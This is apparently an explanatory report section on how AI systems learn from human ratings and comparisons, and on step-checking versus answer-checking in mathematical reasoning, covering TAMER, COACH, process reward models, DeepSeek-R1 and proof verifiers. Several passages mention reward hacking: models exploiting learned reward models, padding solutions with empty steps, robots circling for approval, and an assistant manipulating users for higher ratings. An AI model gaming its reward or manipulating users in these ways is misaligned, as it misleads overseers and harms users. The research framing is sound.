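If a rating isn't a reward, it must be some kind of comparison, and researchers disagree about what the trainer is comparing the action with. Suppose a patient's expected result is 0.4 with bed rest, 0.6 with tablets and 0.8 with exercise, and that 0.1 of the 0.6 for tablets comes from relief on the first night. A doctor rating an adviser sees it recommend tablets. The right rating depends on how the designer intends to use it and, for one of those uses, also on what the adviser usually does.

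| What the rating measures | Adviser that usually recommends bed rest | Adviser that usually recommends exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Whether this is the best action | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shortfall from the best action | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Advantage over current behaviour | +0.2 | −0.2 |

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe a 2013 method called *policy shaping*, which treats ratings as uncertain evidence about the policy that the trainer wants. A simple version shows how such evidence adds up. Suppose an action is as likely as not to be the best one, and each press is independently right with probability $C$. After $\Delta$ more "good" presses than "bad" ones, the probability that the action is best is

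$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

If a trainer is right 60 per cent of the time, ten more "good" presses than "bad" ones raise the probability that the action is good to about 98 per cent. Correct ratings can outweigh wrong ones, and repeated approval makes the agent more certain about the action without adding to its reward. But the calculation assumes that the trainer's errors are independent, so it offers no protection against a doctor who is convinced of a mistaken view and repeats the same error.

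Policy shaping and TAMER both assume that a trainer's rating of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider labelled from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

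The researchers compared ratings of the first step of that third round, the same step in the same place for everyone. The mean rating was +9.8 from people who had previously watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched an alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had watched a good dog. A designer who treated these ratings as fixed facts about the step would reach a different conclusion about it depending on when the trainer gave them.

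MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that advantage over current behaviour is a good model of human ratings. Their experiment shows that ratings depend on current behaviour, but the results fit the advantage model only partly. An alright dog that keeps taking its usual route has an advantage of zero, so the model predicts a neutral rating, but trainers gave it the lowest rating of the three groups. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of criticism. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.

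Their algorithm, COACH, uses each rating to change the policy directly, without first building a model of what the trainer likes. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi$, a rating $h$ of action $a$ in state $s$ changes them by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,h\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence does nothing. If the ratings equal the advantages, the policy settles at a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. The ratings also fade on their own, because an action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

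A TAMER agent can unlearn a behavior when its trainer starts rewarding it less. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was lower than the reward TAMER had predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction until driving forward had the higher predicted reward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

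COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so this demonstrates what COACH can do but isn't a fair comparison. In principle, COACH also requires more knowledge from a trainer. Someone giving exact advantages would need to know both the agent's policy and the long-term value of the action. In practice, the trainer guesses the policy by watching the agent.

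Ratings that change during training also fall outside the classic theory of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds hints to an existing reward. In that theory, hints are safe if each one equals the change in some fixed score attached to states. Without discounting, these changes sum to zero around any loop, so the agent can't gain extra reward from the hints by repeating a loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods for guiding agents with changing signals, including interactive human training. According to the review, the relationship between how fast the guidance adapts and how stably the agent learns is still unresolved.

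### Comparing clips of behaviour

Developers who ask people which of two pieces of behaviour is better face the same question about what the answers mean. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward inside it, which researchers call its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

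$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the clip, and the stars mark values that assume the agent acts optimally afterwards. Each term is zero if the action is optimal and positive otherwise.

One of the paper's examples compares two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Partial return ranks the first clip higher because the scrape is penalised, while the coming crash falls outside the clip. Regret ranks the second clip higher, as most viewers presumably would.

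Another example shows the difference between a good decision and a lucky one. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. Someone who judges only outcomes, and does so consistently, ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss third in both cases, so the agent can't learn from these rankings whether to gamble, however many it receives. Someone who judges decisions prefers the gamble when a win is worth 11, even if the agent then loses, and prefers the safe option when a win is worth 9.

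Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best policies, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes are not. They also collected comparisons from people who watched an agent make deliveries on a grid. Regret predicted these comparisons better than partial return did, and reward functions learned using regret led to policies closer to what people wanted.

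Judging by regret is much more demanding, however. Anyone who sees who won can rank the clips of the gamble by outcome, but ranking them by decision requires knowing the odds and the stakes. The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, and the researchers accept that this will be less true where people have less expertise. They suspect that people can probably judge by either outcome or decision, depending on their training and how the interface phrases the question. A developer who doesn't control these factors may collect a mixture of both kinds of judgement.

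### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most developers who train systems on comparisons still assume that people judge by partial return, and their systems often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people judge by regret, the model that developers fit to people's comparisons estimates the *optimal advantage* rather than a reward function. The optimal advantage is $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, or regret with the sign reversed.

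Using exact optimal advantage as a reward is unnecessary but harmless. The best action in each state scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent gets it only by always choosing a best action. The agent can't increase its total by repeating a loop of actions. It could find the same policy without reinforcement learning by taking the top-scoring action in each state.

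Errors in a learned estimate can bring positive circuits back. Suppose the model scores the best action in each of four neighbouring states as +0.1 instead of 0, and the agent can move around them in a circle. A hundred steps of circling then earn 10, while acting perfectly should earn 0. Knox and colleagues find that such errors matter only if the top score in some state differs from zero, and that the harm depends on the most that any loop can earn. They recommend an agent that simply takes the top-scoring action in each state, without considering the total a loop would earn, which is close to what TAMER does with ratings.

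Reading a rating as an advantage also makes sense of how developers have trained chatbots. The methods behind systems such as ChatGPT trained the model to maximise the score of one reply at a time. This would ignore the reply's effects on the rest of the conversation if the score were a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken those effects into account. This defence depends on the rater's foresight. If the rater doesn't think about the next turn, the score won't reflect it, even if the developer calls the score an advantage.

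### Can trainers teach what they cannot do?

Rating an action is easier than demonstrating it. For example, a trainer who can't fly a helicopter can still see it wobble. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) tested learning from ratings on the Atari game Bowling. They replaced TAMER's simple model of ratings with a neural network that took images of the screen as input. Because feedback was scarce, they first trained part of the network to compress the images, then had the agent learn repeatedly from stored ratings.

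Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen. Six of the agents beat their trainers' average scores, and the other three matched them. On average, the agents passed their trainers after seven minutes of training and an expert human player after fifteen. Several reinforcement learning methods that learned from the game's score had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after days of training. Beating the expert is stronger evidence of the agents' skill than beating the trainers, who were not bowling experts and whose ability was measured over only two games.

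People can train an agent to outperform them at a task. How the trainers gave feedback matters for extending this result to harder tasks. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers in their bowling experiment tended to wait to see how many pins fell before pressing a key, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The agent learned better when the researchers spread credit for each keypress evenly over the actions in about the last four seconds than when they assumed that trainers reacted quickly.

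The trainers were nominally rating actions, but much of what they knew came from seeing the results. They didn't need to know which position and spin would produce a strike, because they could see how the throw turned out in time to press the key. If the screen had gone dark as the ball left the bowler's hand, they would have had to recognize a good throw without seeing its result.

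## In mathematics, is it better to check every step or only the answer?

Mathematics is well suited to comparing the two kinds of feedback because a computer can check a final answer against a key and a person can check the solution line by line. The evidence so far favours checking steps when picking the best of several finished solutions. For large-scale training, checking answers has worked better, at least on problems with short answers. The two main experiments on step-checking are less informative about overseers who cannot judge correctness, because the people who labelled the steps could see the right answer.

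### Choosing among many solutions

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so developers can give it the same problem many times and collect different solutions. One way to choose among them is *majority voting*, which takes the most common final answer. This requires no overseer, but it fails if the model reaches a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

Developers can also choose between checking every step and checking only the answer when they train a reward model. To build an outcome reward model, they compare the final answer of each training solution with an answer key, then train a second model to predict which solutions are right. To build a process reward model, they need someone to label the steps. Labellers usually stop at the first mistake.

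Because a process reward model scores every step, developers have to combine the scores. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply together the probabilities $p_i$ that each of the $n$ steps is correct:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps that each look 98 per cent likely to be correct gives a score of 0.82. If one of them looks only 30 per cent likely, the score falls to 0.25, so a single weak step can give a whole solution a low score. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions, since twenty steps at 98 per cent score only 0.67.

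Developers can use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of N solutions, a method called *best-of-N*, or they can add up the scores for each answer and pick the answer with the highest total, which is called a weighted vote. Suppose three solutions reach the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, while one reaches 14 and scores 0.8. Best-of-N gives 14, but the weighted vote gives 12 because the three scores add up to 0.9.

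### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The researchers used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing, and built every version of their system from the same language model.

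One version of the model was given five worked examples and after that learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The researchers count this as process supervision, although nobody rated the model's own steps. With majority voting over 96 solutions, the version trained on answers got 23.5 per cent of the test problems wrong, and the version trained on human solutions got 22.3 per cent wrong. Answers took much less work to supply, since each was one to four *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write), while a full solution was hundreds.

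The difference appeared in the reasoning. For each version, raters looked for mistakes in the solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. On average, they found at least one mistake in 19.8 per cent of the answer-trained version's solutions and 11.4 per cent of the imitator's. Out of a hundred test problems, that is roughly 15 right answers with faulty reasoning for the answer-trained version and 9 for the imitator.

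The faults vary in seriousness. In one solution, the model correctly multiplied six face masks a day by two, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". A teacher would worry much more about another solution, in which the model multiplied 80 by 0.02 to get 1.6 litres of water in a boat, then gave the correct final answer, 16.

Raters also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. If both raters had to find one, the rates were 7.9 per cent for the answer-trained version and 4.8 per cent for the other. If one rater was enough, they were 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. The answer-trained version did worse either way, but the gap was about 3 points under the first rule and 14 under the second. The two raters gave the same verdict on 87 per cent of solutions, but they would often agree by chance because most solutions are sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 means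 chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The same pool of raters agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.915, on the location of the first mistake in the solutions used to train the process reward model. Uesato and colleagues suggest that solutions with wrong answers often contain a clear mistake, while mistakes in solutions with right answers can be subtle. This is a problem for step-checking, which is supposed to add most when the final answer matches the answer key. The raters were also screened. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the training labels of four of those 21.

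The raters who labelled steps for the process reward model saw GSM8K's reference solution next to the model's attempt. They had to mark the first step that stated something incorrect, or that made the correct solution impossible to reach "without undoing that step". The label therefore combined validity and usefulness. Both are fairly easy to judge with a worked solution, so these raters, unlike the overseers this report is about, could judge correctness. The experiment measures how much accurate step labels help, but not whether people could supply them for problems they can't solve. Researchers have tested that separately, using judges who have no reference solution.

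### When an answer-trained model checks the steps

The labels covered 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on final answers. They used each model both to choose among solutions and to provide rewards for further training.

| How the model learned to solve problems | How the researchers chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers (range between raters) |
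|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| By imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| From final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| By imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| By imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| From an outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
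| By imitation, then from an outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| By imitation, then from a process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Surprisingly, using it to choose among the imitator's solutions still cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. That rate covers only solutions with right answers, so the reward model must have learned something about the steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time.

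This is partly because the answer labels mark every step of a failed solution as a failure. If a solution starts well and goes wrong at the sixth step, no model could predict that from reading the first. But the result was similar on the last step alone, where the two sets of labels differ only when faulty reasoning reaches a right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself.

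If so, a developer with an answer key can get much of the benefit of step-checking without paying anyone to check steps. Later researchers went further and generated step labels automatically from answers. The last two rows of the table also support relying on answers, since the outcome reward model did at least as well as the process reward model as a source of rewards. But the comparison isn't clean, because the process reward model began as a copy of the outcome reward model and then trained on far fewer labels. Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Outside mathematics, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a model trained to predict those ratings would not learn to score the manipulation lower.

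### Harder problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps, and OpenAI released these labels as the PRM800K dataset. The labellers had the final answers but no reference solutions, so they knew whether each attempt had reached the right answer but had to find any mistakes themselves.

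The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used each method to choose one. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2 per cent of problems with the process reward model, 72.4 per cent with the outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent with majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right, and a reward model with exploitable weaknesses tends to pick them.

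On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, the process reward model got 72.9 per cent right, the outcome reward model 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent. The outcome reward model beat majority voting only on the competition questions and did worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

These figures don't isolate the effect of checking steps, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many, while the process reward model trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. Checking only the answer also counts a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which might hurt the outcome reward model for reasons unrelated to feedback on steps.

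Collecting enough human labels to separate these effects would have cost too much, so the researchers used their large process reward model as the labeller. They took the same solutions and trained small reward models on three kinds of label:

- the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- the large model's verdict on the whole solution
- whether the final answer matched the key

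The small models trained on step verdicts were the best at choosing solutions at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the large model's overall verdicts came second, and those trained on the answer key came last. The gap between second and last place shows the harm from counting solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The gap between first and second shows the benefit of knowing where the mistake is. When a ten-step solution fails, step labels identify which step contains the first mistake, while the overall verdict leaves all ten as possibilities. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a reward model learns little from being told only that another one failed.

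This seems to me the best evidence in either paper that feedback on steps carries extra information, although the labeller was itself trained on labels from people who could see the answers. The researchers also needed the answer key to pick out convincing solutions with wrong answers, and they estimate that concentrating on those solutions got them 2.6 times as much from each label.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato's team found so little difference in final answers between step feedback and answer feedback. In their own results, a small amount of step feedback works about as well as a large amount of answer feedback, and larger amounts of step feedback work better.

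An *alignment tax* is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes this tax as negative for process supervision, at least in mathematics, because rewarding human-approved reasoning also produced more correct answers. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether this would hold in other fields. The comparison also used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so it did not test what happens when a model is trained for thousands of steps to maximize a reward model's score.

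### Training on answers alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried checking every step and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from rewards for final results. On mathematics problems, a simple program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. On programming problems, a computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format, but nobody judged the reasoning itself.

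For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm estimated the advantage of solution $i$ by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If four of the sixteen solutions are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer gets as much credit as the step that corrected it. The algorithm therefore relies on mistakes appearing more often in solutions that fail.

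This training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition with numerical answers, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent with majority voting. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. It also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, unsurprisingly, since its training did not reward readability. DeepSeek trained the follow-up model, R1, with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

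*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned reward model ends up exploiting it, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model, which takes considerable resources. The paper presents this as DeepSeek's own experience rather than proof that the method can't work, and it gives no figures on the failure.

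Only the first two reasons are specific to checking steps. The third applies to any learned judge, and DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning problems. It did use a reward model for general helpfulness, where no answer key exists, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman's team had tested them. The two results are therefore compatible, because a reward model can accurately judge the solutions a model already writes and still fail once that model is trained to maximize the reward model's score.

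Some of the trouble may come from how training combines the scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes reward hacking with process reward models mainly to the usual practice of summing future rewards, and proposes using the minimum instead. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a sum of 2.9. Adding three empty remarks that score 0.9 each raises the sum to 5.6, but the minimum stays at 0.2 because the bad step is still there. Knox and Stone's robots circled for much the same reason, collecting approval for steps that made no overall progress.

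### Grading whole proofs

Checking only the answer helps little when the task is to prove something, because the question already states the conclusion and every attempt reaches it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs, and often declared flawed proofs correct when asked to check them. DeepSeek, which produced the paper, had earlier dropped learned judges for reasoning, but went back to building one because of these failures.

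Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a model, the *verifier*, to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. They rewarded it for getting close to the mathematicians' grade, so a verifier that correctly gave a proof 0 earned full reward even if it had invented the problems it listed.

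A verifier can give the right grade while listing problems that aren't real, just as a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the grade, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgement as well. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second model also supplied those scores.

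The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work. The verifier's grade for the proof made up 76 per cent of the model's reward, and the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment made up the other 24. A model that wrote a worthless proof and called it perfect got nothing. If it admitted the proof was worthless and explained why, it could get 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earned 1, so the best strategy was to find and fix any problems before handing in the proof.

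In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with repeated runs of the verifier. If no run found a problem that survived a second check, the proof counted as correct. If each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, 64 runs will all miss it in about one flawed proof in 850, but repetition doesn't help with flaws that the verifier can't recognise at all. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

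Human experts graded the final results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it kept a pool of proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and rewrote the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds.

It isn't obvious whether grading a proof counts as action feedback or outcome feedback. The verifier grades a finished product, but it has to read the proof's steps to do so. It doesn't judge the hours of private reasoning before the proof, as in Byrnes's example of the AI system that brainstorms before proposing an email. This may be the most convenient arrangement for an overseer, since the agent can search however it likes as long as it ends by writing something checkable.

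Reading the steps in order can still mislead a checker about where a proof went wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an early mistake can look reasonable until a later step depends on it. Suppose a solution begins, "The car drives for two hours, so t = 120", and then multiplies 120 by a speed in metres per second. A checker who works forward will accept the first line, because it is correct if t is in minutes, and reject the multiplication, though the problem began with the choice of units. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether the earlier steps support each step and whether that step supports the next one. They prove that the first test alone can't always find the earliest sign of trouble, and report better results than existing checkers on several kinds of reasoning. Their argument also gives some reason to doubt training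 labels based on a person's judgment of where the first mistake is.

### Results that need little insight to check

One result from 2026 was far easier to check than to find. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's AI model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close to each other always land in different places. The conjecture held that no two points anywhere would then land in the same place, so another polynomial map could undo the first.

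The counterexample fits on a few lines. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), gives the three outputs as

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2),\\
&z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2),\\
&2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3.
\end{aligned}$$

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some calculus but no new ideas.

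Finding the map was harder than checking it. A determinant of this size could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and here they all cancel. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a case. His post explains the example in more natural terms, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the construction works. Mathematicians could be certain of the result before they understood it. An overseer scoring Fable's ideas one by one for promise would have needed an understanding that experts were still developing after they had the answer.

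In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. They also extended the counterexample to every dimension above three. They make no claim about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

A proof checker matters more for results that no short calculation can confirm. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, for example, states that any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron are joined by a path along its edges whose length is at most some polynomial in the polyhedron's size. No single polyhedron can refute this, because a larger polynomial would always cover it. A disproof has to show that the shortest paths outgrow every polynomial. If Lean checked such a proof, a mathematician could trust it without following it.

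Someone must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. If a formal version of the Hirsch conjecture fixed one polynomial in advance, a single polyhedron might refute it. Lean would correctly accept the refutation, but this would not settle the real conjecture. The thousands of flawed Lean statements in Gupta and Joshi's review suggest that such errors are common.

Ramos and colleagues had Isabelle compute the determinant of the Jacobian and also prove that its nine entries are the partial derivatives of the map, as the conjecture requires, rather than assume that the formulas they typed in were correct. They also defined what it means for a map to have a polynomial inverse and proved that this one has none, so readers don't have to infer it from the three points. A mathematician still has to read those definitions and decide whether they capture the original question,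 but that takes much less work than finding the map.

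## Can the quality of each step be worked out from results alone?

Developers can score each step of a solution without paying people to check it. A computer completes the solution many times from that step, and the step's score is how often the final answer is right. This works only if someone already knows the right answer.

### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They estimate it in four stages:

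1. Cut a solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, the *completer*, finish it $N$ times.
3. Compare each continuation's final answer $a_j$ with the correct answer $a^*$.
4. Score the step by the share that match:

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*].$$

Researchers call this a *Monte Carlo* estimate because it measures a probability by repeated random trials. Here the probability is the value of the position after the step, assuming the completer takes over from there.

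Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed when the completer takes over after the third step, and 2 of 8 succeed when it takes over after the fourth. The estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the fourth step has an advantage of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which makes it the first place to look for a mistake.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate, though. If the true success rate were 50 per cent both before and after a step, the completer would still get 6 or more right before it and 2 or fewer after it about one time in 48. In a large dataset, that would make thousands of harmless steps look like mistakes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore proposes training reward models on the count, 2 successes out of 8, instead of treating 25 per cent as the exact success rate.

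Wang, Li and colleagues trained their own reward model on a cruder label, which counted a step as good if at least one of its 8 continuations reached the right answer. The fourth step above would pass because two of its continuations succeeded. The rule gets more lenient with more continuations. A step from which the completer succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of passing with 4 continuations, 34 per cent with 8 and 96 per cent with 64. When the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand, the automatic labels matched 86 per cent of them with 4 continuations, and accuracy fell as they added more.

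The reward model still worked when the researchers used it to choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from MATH. With solutions from a large Llama 2 model, it chose a correct one 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent for an outcome reward model and 39.4 per cent for majority voting. On MATH it also beat a reward model trained on OpenAI's human step labels, but that comparison favoured the automatic labels because their dataset was about four times as large and the human labels described mistakes made by a different language model.

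Further training with rewards from the process reward model raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3 per cent. Before this training, using the process reward model to choose among the smaller model's solutions gave 37.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.1 per cent for majority voting. After the training, majority voting did better, with 42.3 per cent to the reward model's 41.1. Wang, Li and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model it had helped to train.

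### Repairs, luck and hard problems

A completer's success rate can be a poor guide to whether a step is valid. A good completer may correct a mistake, so the faulty step scores well. In an example from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gave a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another, the model gave a low score to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10.

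Continuations can also reach the right answer by luck. On a question with four possible answers, a completer that only guesses is right a quarter of the time. A step that ruins the solution would score 2 out of 8 on average. Under the lenient rule it would pass 90 per cent of the time, since one correct guess in 8 is enough.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors for four completers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. On questions that a completer rarely solved, it tended to fail even from correct steps, so the labels put the first mistake too early. Labels from a strong Qwen model sometimes put the first mistake too late, mostly on questions it usually solved, because it kept repairing the mistake until later ones accumulated. Both errors are systematic, so more continuations would not remove them.

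As part of their remedy, Ding and colleagues propose dividing a step's score by the completer's success rate on the whole question. If a weak completer solves a question 40 per cent of the time from the start and 30 per cent after a certain step, the corrected score is 0.75. A strong completer with rates of 80 and 60 per cent gives the same score. The correction makes labels from different completers comparable, but a faulty step still scores well if the completer repairs the mistake. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines Monte Carlo scores with the verdicts of a language model that reads the step, so its method again depends on a judge that can recognise a sound step.

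Monte Carlo labels rate individual steps, but their information comes from outcomes. Someone has to supply the correct answer to every training question, and the completer must sometimes reach it. An overseer can therefore use the method without being able to follow the reasoning, but not without an answer key. The computer must also be able to restart the work from the same point. It can finish a proof eight times from line four, but a clinic can't give the same patient eight different courses of treatment from the same starting condition. And if the continuations exploit a flaw in the answer check, a step that sets up the exploit gets a high score.

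### Learning to check steps by predicting results

A model can also learn to check steps using only outcomes as feedback, without generating continuations. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a language model read finished solutions, write out its reasoning, label each step valid or invalid, and predict whether the final result was right. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and nobody scored the step labels. The researchers expected that careful checking would improve the predictions, so rewarding correct predictions would also reinforce careful checking.

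The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 3,200 solutions, each labelled only as right or wrong. Its score on ProcessBench, where the model has to find the first mistake or recognise that there is none, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A related model scored 77.7 after this training, compared with 61.7 after training on Monte Carlo labels instead. Training improved the related model's step-checking by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it did not.

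The trained model was much better at finding mistakes but hardly better at choosing answers. Given eight solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 before training.

The method also worked less well on agent tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools on a customer's behalf. The model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. Another model improved on average but got worse on one of the four tests. Fan and colleagues think the method transferred less well because steps and results are less closely connected in agent tasks. A wrong answer in mathematics usually follows from an invalid step, whereas an agent may fail without taking a clearly wrong step, because it never looked something up.

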